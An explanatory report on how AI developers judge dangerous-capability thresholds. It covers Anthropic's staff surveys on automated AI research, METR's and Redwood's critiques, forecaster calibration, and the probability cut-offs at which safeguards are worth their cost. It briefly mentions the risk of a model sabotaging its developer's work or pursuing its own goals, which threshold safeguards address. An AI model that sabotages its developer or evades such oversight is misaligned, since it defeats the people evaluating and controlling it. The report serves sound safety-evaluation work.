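### Anthropic's fourfold gain

Similar estimates from Anthropic's staff matter more, because the company's threshold for automated research depends on how much AI speeds up AI progress. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people about Claude Opus 4.6, a predecessor of Mythos Preview. METR considers their answers consistent with the 2x gain that its own respondents reported. For Mythos Preview, 130 people answered a poll on the company's internal chat and put their gain at around 4x. This poll was separate from the survey that asked 18 people whether the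 model could replace an entry-level researcher. The increase between models may be real, but the larger poll may also have reached different people or worded the question differently.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains why outsiders should not take the figure literally. Redwood complains that Anthropic published neither the question nor how long people spent answering it. "Four times as productive" could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI is worth as much to the company as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The second claim is much stronger, because last week's work probably included things that people did only because AI made them quick.

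Redwood's best guess for the stronger version is 1.55x, held with low confidence, and it believes that well-informed Anthropic employees would also say something closer to 1.5x than 4x. To show what is at stake, it offers a rough formula for the speed of AI research:

speed of research = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. If staff work only 1.55 times as fast, which is Redwood's guess, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast.

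The formula is uncertain, and Anthropic evidently uses a very different one. Redwood calculates that staff would need to work about 5.3 times as fast to double the rate of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about 40x if that gain was the poll's 4x. Even if staff judged their own productivity perfectly, the two organisations would still disagree about how close the threshold was.

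In July 2026 Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the gain without asking anyone's opinion. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not sped up the other half. A standard economic model then gives:

gain per researcher = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The estimate stays close to 2.8 whether coding and other research work are good or poor substitutes for each other. It is much more sensitive to code quality. AI may write more lines than a person would to do the same job, and the central estimate in METR's 2025 trial was 1.83 times as many. Correcting for that, and for AI helping less with important code, lowers the gain to about 2x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

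That is well below 4x, but it doesn't prove that the staff exaggerated. Kwa counted only the help that AI gives with coding, and a researcher may also benefit from AI in planning experiments or reading papers. Anthropic's follow-up of early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own provides better evidence of exaggeration. The contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind.

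### Too slow on benchmarks

When experts have predicted AI's test scores, they have mostly made the opposite mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, biology, climate or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what AI went on to achieve.

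| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On its own, none of these numbers is strong evidence of poor calibration, since about one in five events given a 21% probability should happen. But all four results exceeded what the forecasters thought likely. If the four results were independent, the chance of seeing all of them would be about 1 in 500 under the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters'.

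The four errors weren't independent. If AI as a whole advances faster than people expect, it will beat expectations in mathematics, exams and reading together. The forecasters arguably made a single mistake about the speed of AI progress, which led to all four errors. They didn't underestimate technology in general, since they expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got.

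Later surveys found the same error. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted the best model would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. A reader of the post pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, only two more than earlier models had solved between them. Progress may therefore have been less sudden than the percentages suggest, but the forecast was still about five years too late.

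Experts sometimes underestimate what existing models can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most predicted that it would take until after 2030 for AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The institute and SecureBio then tested the models and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched that team by April 2025. *AI and biological risk* reports that o3 also beat 94% of individual expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

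The virology forecast is the most similar of these predictions to a threshold judgement, because it concerned a predefined level of a dangerous ability. The delay also mattered by the experts' own estimates, since the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level.

### Too generous about novices in the laboratory

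A model that scores highly on a virology test may not be able to help a novice do virology in a laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site tested this in a trial published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt the steps involved in reconstructing a virus. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Half the novices, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use several AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed.

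Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts were more accurate than the virologists but less accurate than the superforecasters. The virologists knew the most about laboratory work and did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so their ranking could be partly luck.

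Only about five novices succeeded without AI and four with it, which is too few to rule out a small benefit from AI. But the result is clearly inconsistent with anything like the effect the forecasters expected, which would have meant about 20 successes in the AI group.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results and one another's predictions. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasters agreed much more than before. They may have been responding to the new evidence or just moving towards the group, and nobody can check which until after 2028.

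In the two biology results, experts underestimated how well AI would answer questions about laboratory work and overestimated how much it would help people do the work. METR's trial produced the same combination in programming, where models with impressive benchmark scores slowed down experienced developers. Thresholds usually concern real-world harm, so an evaluator has to estimate that harm from test scores, and in both trials people misjudged how scores would translate into real-world effects.

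### Asking the same panel nine months later

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has put a new set of questions to a large group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public roughly every month since mid-2025. In April and May 2026 it repeated, for the first time, a question from its first survey. Panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9.

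The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who replied both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Across all participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than that.

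The rise is only weak evidence that the first answers were too low. A calibrated judge's revisions should average out to zero over many questions, but this is a single question, and everyone had lived through the same nine months of AI news, so the 264 revisions amount to something closer to one. The rise is also small compared with how much individual answers moved. The people who dropped by more than a level had seen the same rapid progress as those who rose. Some of them may have had good reasons, but others probably just gave a different answer on a different day, as Slovic's handicappers did.

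The experts may still be underestimating AI progress. The same survey asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, which was already most of the predicted increase.

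A forecast can also give more than a 50% chance to something that does happen, yet expect it too late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The experts answered in August and September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

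If that 60% were spread evenly over the years to the end of 2040, the chance of a solution within the first year would be only about 4%. If AI did solve one of the problems that soon, a simple scoring method would still rate the 60% as a fairly good forecast, even though the experts would have thought such an early solution very unlikely. A developer that needs a year to prepare stronger safeguards should therefore ask evaluators both whether and when they expect AI to cross a threshold.

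### Direction and overconfidence need different corrections

Experts whose estimates are consistently too high or too low need a different correction from experts who are overconfident. Suppose an evaluator gives ten models a 20% probability of having crossed a capability threshold and ten others an 80% probability, and five of the first ten turn out to have crossed it. That result alone doesn't show which correction the evaluator needs. If five of the second ten also crossed, the evaluator was overconfident and should move all these estimates towards 50%. If all of the second ten crossed, the estimates were too low throughout, and moving the 80% estimates towards 50% would make them worse.

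Most of the evidence about AI experts concerns the direction of their errors. METR's developers gave a single number for their speed-up without saying how sure they were, so the trial can't show that they were overconfident. The tournament forecasters did give probabilities, but they erred in the same direction on all four AI questions. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the mathematics olympiad looks like overconfidence, though a general underestimate of AI would also explain it. Better evidence of overconfidence comes from people outside AI, such as Friedman's national security officials, who answered dozens of questions whose correct answers varied.

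How much these errors affect a threshold judgement depends on the threshold. METR's trial is most relevant to automated research, where developers use staff estimates of productivity as evidence. The trial is a reason to discount those estimates, but it doesn't show by how much, because both the models and the users have changed since then.

For biological weapons, evaluators usually have the model's scores, so they don't need to predict them. Their harder task is to estimate what a novice could do with the model, and the one laboratory trial suggests they may overestimate this. That error would at least lead to more caution. Evaluators who haven't tested the latest models may make the more dangerous error of assuming that AI can't yet do something it already can.

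Neither trial provides much evidence about how well a model can find and exploit software flaws unaided. Both measured what people achieved with AI's help, and some of the difficulty came from the people, a problem that a model working alone does not have.

A developer could find out which way its own evaluators lean by having them predict each test result before they run the test. It should compare their predictions with two simple rules: that nothing will change, and that the recent trend will continue. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either rule across the 38 questions, partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

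A good record on such questions is only a modest reason to trust a forecaster. The tournament's most accurate forecasters held much the same range of views on the risk of human extinction as the least accurate, so short-run accuracy did not show whose long-run view to trust.

A few people have tried to predict threshold verdicts. Around the start of 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) asked 421 respondents whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its models by the end of the year, with one question for each of the four areas of risk in OpenAI's policy at the time. By May, OpenAI had reported higher levels for cybersecurity and for models' ability to act autonomously, which settled two questions. It had also dropped persuasion from the policy and redefined the area that covered biological weapons, so nobody could score the other two. Even the settled questions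 tested only whether people could predict OpenAI's decisions, which is easier than knowing whether those decisions were right. Questions about the result of a named test, under conditions fixed in advance, could still have been scored after the policy changed.

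## Wording the question and following up the answers

Nobody can score an answer fairly if the respondent and the questioner understood the question differently. Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026, when it asked 16 of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, could replace an entry-level researcher. Five thought it already could or soon would. Anthropic followed up with only those five, then published a result of 0 out of 16.

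### How five positive answers became none

Anthropic's threshold for automated research was lower then than it is now. A model crossed it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Most of the company's automated tests for this had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic asked whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for such a researcher within three months, if staff improved the software and tools around it.

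Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of its models. This time the company included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance jobs, because heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who have hardly used a model can't judge it well. It didn't decide beforehand how many positive answers would mean that the model had crossed the threshold, but it expected a model that had crossed it to get many, from most or all parts of the company.

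| | First answers | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
| Replacement likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Replacement already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

The single "no direct answer" became known only through an outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic sensibly contacted all five because several had apparently contradicted themselves. For instance, some had also answered that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it hardly made them more productive. Anthropic reported that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

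Someone who misread the question answered a different one, so correcting their answer makes the count more accurate. But someone who changed their mind on reflection may have been right the first time. Anthropic didn't publish how many of the five were in each group.

The question itself probably caused some of the confusion. Anthropic's account of the answers refers to replacing a researcher in the respondent's own domain, whereas the threshold covered entry-level researchers in general. An engineer who maintains data pipelines might truthfully answer that the model could do a junior colleague's job, yet still think it hopeless at designing experiments.

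The other 11 answers may also have included odd combinations. Staff estimated that the model raised their own productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%. If the person who answered 700% also called replacement unlikely, that was worth asking about too. Anthropic chose whom to contact by their answer to the main question, so it would have missed such a case.

### Correcting only one side

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a newsletter about the model's system card, thezvi wondered whether the conversations had amounted to reminding people how important it was not to answer yes. METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, but considered this a minor issue. It had no reason to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but couldn't rule this out because it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

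Following up with only the people who gave one of the answers can distort the count, even if nobody is pressured to change their mind. Suppose that four of 16 people believe a model meets the threshold, and that 20% of both groups give the wrong answer by mistake because they misread the question or tick the wrong box. On average, 3.2 of the four believers answer yes (4 × 0.8), and so do 2.4 of the 12 others (12 × 0.2), so the first count is 5.6, which is too high. If the developer contacts everyone who answered yes and corrects their mistakes, the count falls to 3.2. This is too low, because it still omits the 0.8 believers who answered no by mistake. The developer has to check everyone to get the true figure of 4.

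| Average count out of 16 | If 4 truly believe | If 6 truly believe |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| After correcting only the positive answers | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| After correcting all answers | 4 | 6 |

With four believers, the one-sided correction still helps, because it reduces the average error from 1.6 people to 0.8. With six, it makes matters worse, increasing the error from 0.8 to 1.2. In general, if n people answer, k of them truly believe and e is the share of wrong answers:

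first count = k(1 − e) + (n − k)e, which is off by (n − 2k)e

count after correcting only the positive answers = k(1 − e), which is too low by ke

The corrected count is further from the truth than the original when k exceeds a third of n. One-sided follow-up is therefore least reliable when many people believe the model has crossed the threshold, which is also when a developer most needs to hear from them.

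The same arithmetic partly supports Anthropic's result, though. If four of its 16 respondents had been believers, a one-sided correction could have reduced the count to zero only if all four had answered no by mistake. At an error rate of 20%, that would happen about once in 625 surveys (0.2⁴). A single believer would be missed one time in five. If nobody believed, mistakes alone would still produce five or more positive answers about one time in five. So if the conversations only corrected misreadings, the 11 people Anthropic didn't contact probably included very few believers.

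All this assumes that people misread the question in both directions equally often. They may mostly imagine an easier threshold than the real one, as some of Anthropic's five did, in which case there would be few mistaken negatives and following up only the positives would do little harm. Anthropic could have got some idea of how common mistaken negatives were by also contacting five of the 11, chosen at random.

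### The person who never answered

The system card's detailed section gives both the first answers and the follow-up, but its summary gives only the follow-up result of zero. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader assessment of the dangers from all its models, also leaves out the first answers and states that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold as defined.

METR spent March and April reviewing the report's section on automated research, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly said the model was below the threshold. Anthropic had counted this person as a no because they were "clearly answering something different". METR's original review said this wrongly counted a missing response as a negative one, and rated it a significant issue. METR dropped the point from an updated version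 because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

Even one answer out of 16 matters here, because "none of the participants" is a much stronger claim than "none of the 15 who answered", particularly when the sixteenth person's first answer was positive. Anthropic may well be right that this person had misunderstood. If so, it could have asked the question again more clearly, or reported the answer as missing.

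Another small change of wording made the result look firmer. In the survey, staff judged what the model could do after "modest" improvements to the software around it, but the report omitted "modest". A reader would therefore think that staff had ruled out replacement even after three months of all-out work on that software, which nobody had asked them about.

### What "unlikely" can hide

METR's more serious objection was about the answer scale. The lowest option on the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought replacement almost impossible had to tick the same box as someone who gave it a 45% chance. Anthropic would have got 0 of 16 whether all 16 people privately put the chance at 1% or at 45%.

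thezvi had made much the same complaint in February. A developer that wants to rule out a threshold has to show more than that a crossing is unlikely, so asking people whether the chance is above 50% is asking the wrong question. In thezvi's view, a 10% chance should already be enough for the stronger safeguards. The newsletter also questions Anthropic's expectation that a model over the threshold would get many positive answers. The first such model would probably divide opinion, with few people willing to go above 50%. That seems plausible, since people who disagree about what counts as replacing a researcher won't all change their minds in the same month. thezvi also asked how many positive answers would have forced Anthropic to act, and whether one would have been enough. Anthropic had no number.

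Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected to relying on the survey at all. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he called it crazy and against the spirit of Anthropic's original policy, which he thought would probably have required the company to pause development. The milder version in force in February 2026 required only that a model crossing the threshold meet a security standard that Opus 4.6 already met, and that Anthropic make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of models pursuing their own goals. Barnett's complaint is therefore partly that the policy had become weaker, which a better survey would not have fixed.

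thezvi was less harsh about the conclusion than about the process, and thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 under its existing safeguards. The newsletter found it reasonable to read the test results as close to the threshold but not quite there.

### The probability at which safeguards are worth their cost

Whether 50%, 10% or 1% is the right dividing line depends on what the safeguards cost and what they prevent. Suppose that stronger safeguards cost 1 unit, counting money, delay and the inconvenience to honest users. If the model has crossed the threshold, they avoid an average loss of 20 units. If it has not, they avoid nothing. With a probability p that the model has crossed, the safeguards are worth having when:

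p × 20 > 1, so p > 1/20, or 5%

More generally, the cut-off is the cost of safeguards divided by the loss they avoid. A developer that acts only above 50% behaves as if safeguards cost half as much as the loss they avoid. The implied loss is ten times the cost at thezvi's 10% cut-off and 100 times the cost at a 1% cut-off.

The avoided loss is smaller than the worst imaginable harm, because a model over the threshold might never cause that harm, and safeguards might not stop it. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 4,000 units. If a model over the threshold has a 1% chance of causing it without safeguards, and safeguards would prevent half of such disasters, the avoided loss is 20 units (4,000 × 0.01 × 0.5). Nobody knows these numbers well for AI, and reasonable people could put the cut-off at 1% or at 10%. A cut-off of 50% is harder to justify when the harm is thousands of deaths or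 a permanent shift in the balance of power.

A low cut-off means accepting many false alarms. If a developer adds safeguards to 20 models that each have a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold, on average 19 of them will not have needed the safeguards. At these prices, the 20 units the developer spends equal the one loss it avoids on average. Developers who find this wasteful can look for cheaper safeguards, which lower the cut-off further, and use the expensive ones only at higher probabilities.

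Anthropic did something like this with Opus 4.6. It said the model was in a grey zone where it could not cleanly rule out that the threshold had been crossed, so it wrote the report that its policy would have required after a crossing, on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work. The verdict probably changed little in practice, because the model already had the necessary security. A flawed survey would do much more harm if the verdict decided whether the company had to adopt costly new protections.

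With a cut-off of 5%, Anthropic's scale couldn't have helped it decide after the follow-up, because the average probability among those who answered could have been anywhere from 0% to just under 50%. The first answers, taken at face value, were a reason to act, since five of the 16 people gave a probability of 50% or more, which puts the average at about 16% or higher even if the other 11 all gave zero.

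Probabilities near the cut-off also need some caution. If AI evaluators were as overconfident as the national security officials in Friedman's survey, an average answer of 4% would not show that the real risk was below 5%.

Evaluators should give the probability, and the people responsible for the decision should set the cut-off. An evaluator who thinks the safeguards too expensive might be tempted to answer 3% instead of 8%. The company would then count the cost twice, once in the evaluator's answer and again in its cut-off.

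### A survey that told people what was at stake

Anthropic made this separation harder by telling respondents what their answers were for. It called the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 was its name for the next level of safeguards) and said at the top that the answers would be one of its main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities that an entry-level researcher has but "that we don't expect to see" in the model within three months.

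METR thought it was reasonable to mention the purpose, but that the title and opening statement could plausibly make staff slightly more likely to rule the level out. The label on the table might also have anchored them to a low view of the model. METR rated these problems as minor, and nobody has measured their effect. Anthropic could easily measure it by sending half of its staff a version with a neutral title and table and comparing the answers.

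METR also rated the small sample as a minor issue. If one in six of all Anthropic's technical staff had believed that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still contain none of them about one time in 18. A sample of 100 would almost certainly contain several. But a larger sample would not fix the problems of scale and wording, because everyone would answer under the same heading and choose from the same boxes. The result would look more precise but still contain the error they shared.

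METR was more worried that staff might not be able to answer the question well. In its own trial, developers had misjudged how much AI changed their speed even after weeks of using it. METR especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most it might achieve with better tools. Including light users made Anthropic's sample more representative, but it may also have added more unreliable estimates. METR recommended that Anthropic describe how long each group of respondents had used the model and with what access.

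Even a perfect survey would leave two further objections. First, METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully replacing anyone, for instance if models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Second, Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for every other dangerous field of science without arguing that automation would reach AI research first. METR thought this was likely, but wanted evidence.

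### Why METR agreed anyway

Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It added that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

METR's agreement rested largely on other evidence. METR had run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shown METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. These lowered METR's estimate of the risk but would not have been enough by themselves.

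The lack of public reports is good evidence against full automation, because many people had the model and some would have had every reason to announce such a result. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic's own engineers could do with software that outsiders didn't have. It also came too late to inform the decision it now supports. When Anthropic released the model in February, it had the survey, the staff's impressions and a set of tests that were mostly too easy for the model. A conclusion can turn out to be correct even if the evidence for it was poor at the time. A developer that treats a correct conclusion as proof that its method works may rely on the same method when the answer is different.

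METR was not a fully independent reviewer either. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing from the review. It also published no defence of the 50% scale to weigh against METR's criticisms. METR wants future agreements to let the developer remove only sensitive information.

### Expecting the numbers to fall

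In its survey on Claude Mythos Preview two months later, Anthropic got five positive answers (a 50% chance or more) from 18 people, and didn't follow up any of them.

Staff's first answers barely changed between the two surveys, from 5 of 16 (31%) for Opus 4.6 to 5 of 18 (28%) for Mythos Preview, although Anthropic described the newer model as a striking leap on many benchmarks. The published results, 0 of 16 and then 5 of 18, suggest a sharp shift in opinion only because the 0 was counted after follow-up and the 5 before it. The surveys may have reached different people, and samples this small could easily hide a real rise. Some staff might also have read the question more strictly after hearing about the previous round.

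By then the question had become less important, because Anthropic had replaced its old threshold with an early version of its current one, which is much harder to meet. It used the survey only as supporting evidence, and described the results as consistent with Mythos Preview being below an entry-level researcher. This modest claim is probably fair if a model over the threshold would have received many more positive answers.

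Anthropic expects that a dialogue would lower these numbers, which seems to conflict with the rule that a calibrated judge's revisions average out to zero. Whether the two conflict depends on whose probability would fall and why.

Misreadings are the most innocent explanation. If someone gives a 50% chance to an easier threshold, that number was never their probability for the real one, so Anthropic can expect the recorded answer to fall once it explains the question. This does not break the rule, provided that Anthropic's own estimate already allowed for the correction. If it thought that about half of the five positive answers were misreadings, it should have counted only two or three of them.

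Suppose instead that the respondents understood the question and the dialogue only makes them think harder. If their answers were calibrated, further thought should raise some and lower others, with no change on average. A developer that expects reflection to lower the answers nearly every time must believe either that its staff overrate the model, which would be a reason to adjust the numbers immediately, or that its conversations push people in one direction, which would be a reason to distrust the dialogue.

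The experience with Opus 4.6 doesn't help to decide between these explanations, because Anthropic spoke only to people who had answered yes. The number of yes answers could therefore fall or stay the same, but not rise. It would have fallen even if people's answers simply varied from day to day. To learn whether discussion lowers the count, Anthropic would have needed to talk to the people who answered no as well.

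Even when a fall is likely, a developer can't claim the reassurance before having the conversation. Say that it gives a model a 10% chance of having crossed a threshold and plans to question its staff again. It thinks there is an 80% chance that their answers will fall, which would lower its own probability to 4%. If the answers hold up, its probability will rise to 34%. The two cases average out to today's figure:

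0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 34% = 10%

With a cut-off of 5%, the developer should add safeguards now. It could decide against them if it held the conversations and the answers fell. If it skips the conversations and acts as though the answers had fallen, it is using a probability of 4% without the evidence to support it, and ignoring the one-in-five chance that its staff would have stood by their answers.

A small clarification would not have brought the average for Mythos Preview below 5%. With five of the 18 people at 50% or more, the average was at least about 14%. Even if the other 13 had all been at zero, at least four of the five would have had to drop below 50%, most of them a long way below. Clarification might have produced such drops, since all five had changed their answers or failed to confirm them the last time. But that previous result is the weak point in the argument, for the reasons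 METR and thezvi gave.

### A question that people can answer

METR recommended adding an option for very unlikely outcomes, such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. Entering a percentage is better if the developer hasn't settled its cut-off, because the cut-off might fall inside one of the fixed ranges. METR also wanted neutral wording and more respondents. It did not advise on how to state the threshold itself, which several people had apparently got wrong in their first answers.

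For Anthropic's old threshold, a clearer question could read:

> Suppose five engineers spend the next three months building software around this model. They may use any tool the company has today, including experimental ones, but may not train the model further. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the model could then do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, in every research team at the company, with no more supervision than a new employee gets?

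The definition specifies the whole job and every team, so that respondents know it isn't enough for the model to take over one kind of work. But most people know only their own team well, so the developer should also ask for the probability that the model could replace a junior colleague on that team. If the answers differ greatly between teams, the company would learn more from them about where automation is arriving than from a single average.

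The wording has to make clear what the time limit covers. Anthropic's survey allowed three months for improving the software around the model, but a hurried reader could think the question called for a forecast about the next model. It also helps to ask separately what the model can do today. Two of the 16 respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already replace a researcher with the tools it had, which is quite different from thinking it might do so by May.

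Respondents also need to know which tools count, because tools can greatly change the answer. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to speed up a piece of code. Its best result was 190 times the original speed with the standard software around it and 427 times with an experimental version. Anthropic took this as a sign that existing tools, more than the model itself, were holding back some of its ability. thezvi hoped that everyone in the survey had known about the experimental version. Someone who hadn't would probably have underestimated what three months of work could add. Respondents could also interpret "modest" improvements differently, as anything from an afternoon's work to a large project.

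Some people will misunderstand even a precise question. The developer can find them before they answer by describing a few imaginary models and asking which would meet the definition. For example, one might write excellent code but need a person to choose its next task every day. Anyone who counts that model as a full replacement has misunderstood the definition, whether they were about to answer 2% or 90%. Checking at this stage corrects misreadings that would make answers too high as well as too low, and the developer doesn't yet know whose answers it would like to change.

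If conversations are still necessary afterwards, the developer should decide whom to contact before it looks at the results. It could contact everyone, a random sample, or everyone whose own answers conflict in ways it listed beforehand. Interviewers should follow the same script with each person and, if possible, not know that person's original answers. A respondent's manager would be a poor choice of interviewer, as would anyone whose launch date depends on the outcome.

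The developer should publish the original answers beside the revised ones and list anyone who didn't answer as missing. For Opus 4.6, the summary could have reported that five of 16 people gave positive answers at first, that the company contacted only those five, and that four then answered no while one never gave a direct answer. Readers could then have decided for themselves how much weight to give the follow-up.

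## Asking again, alone or in a group

Even when everyone understands the question, some people will change their answers when asked again. One may have remembered a test result they had overlooked, while another may have changed only because a colleague sounded sure. An observer would find it hard to tell these two changes apart.

### Two guesses from one person

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, then unexpectedly asked them to guess again, some immediately and others three weeks later. On average, the mean of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as a guess from someone else, and one three weeks later helped about a third as much. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment in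 *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014) and also found a gain at both intervals.

Much larger samples come from a Dutch casino chain, which invited visitors in 2013, 2014 and 2015 to guess how many small objects were in a transparent container. The players with the closest guesses shared €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem analysed all 1.2 million guesses in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (2018). About 60,000 players a year guessed more than once, and averaging their first two guesses reduced the squared error by 14% to 21% compared with the first guess alone. Some of that gain came from learning, since the second guesses were better than the first and players were free to discuss their guesses with each other.

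Even so, averaging ten guesses from one player was less accurate than averaging one guess each from two players.

Averaging two guesses seemed to help more when players waited between them. It reduced the error by 16% to 18% when players entered both guesses at the same moment, and by about 30% when the guesses were more than five weeks apart. But the players chose when to guess, so those who came back weeks later may have differed in other ways. Van Dolder and van den Assem also note that the replication of Vul and Pashler's experiment didn't find an extra benefit from delay.

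### What averaging removes

A simple model of error, which van Dolder and van den Assem use, explains why a second person is worth more than a second guess. It divides the error in a guess into three parts:

error = m + u + v

Here m is shared error, which is the same for everyone. A personal leaning, u, affects all of one person's guesses but differs between people, and v is random error, which changes with every guess. Over many people and guesses, u and v average out to zero.

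If one person guesses k times, the average of the guesses has this error:

m + u + (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ)/k

The random errors are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so they partly cancel, but m and u are the same in every guess and stay at full size. If n people guess once each, the personal leanings partly cancel too. Writing U for the average of u² and V for the average of v², and assuming that the errors are independent, the expected squared errors are:

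one person, k guesses: m² + U + V/k

n people, one guess each: m² + (U + V)/n

The m² term is not divided by k or n, so repetition does not reduce the shared error. In the casino data, U was about twice V. The table uses that ratio (U = 2, V = 1) and an arbitrary shared error of 1.

| Guesses averaged | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One guess | 4.0 |
| Two guesses by one person | 3.5 |
| Ten guesses by one person | 3.1 |
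| One guess each by two people | 2.5 |
| One guess each by ten people | 1.3 |
| One guess each by unlimited people | 1.0 |

The shared error at the casino could be very large. In 2015 the container held 22,186 objects, but the typical guess was 41,278, or 86% too high, even using an average that limits the influence of enormous numbers. More than 160,000 people had taken part, so adding another 160,000 would have made almost no difference to the error.

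The target for a threshold judgement is the probability that the available evidence supports. Random error makes an evaluator say 20% on Monday and 35% on Thursday, as when Slovic's handicappers ranked the same horses differently on a second try. A personal leaning is a consistent bias, such as a habit of expecting the worst from new models. Weak capability elicitation produces shared error, because everyone who reads the results will underrate the model. Asking one evaluator again reduces only random error, while adding evaluators also reduces the effect of personal leanings. To reduce shared error, a developer needs better tests.

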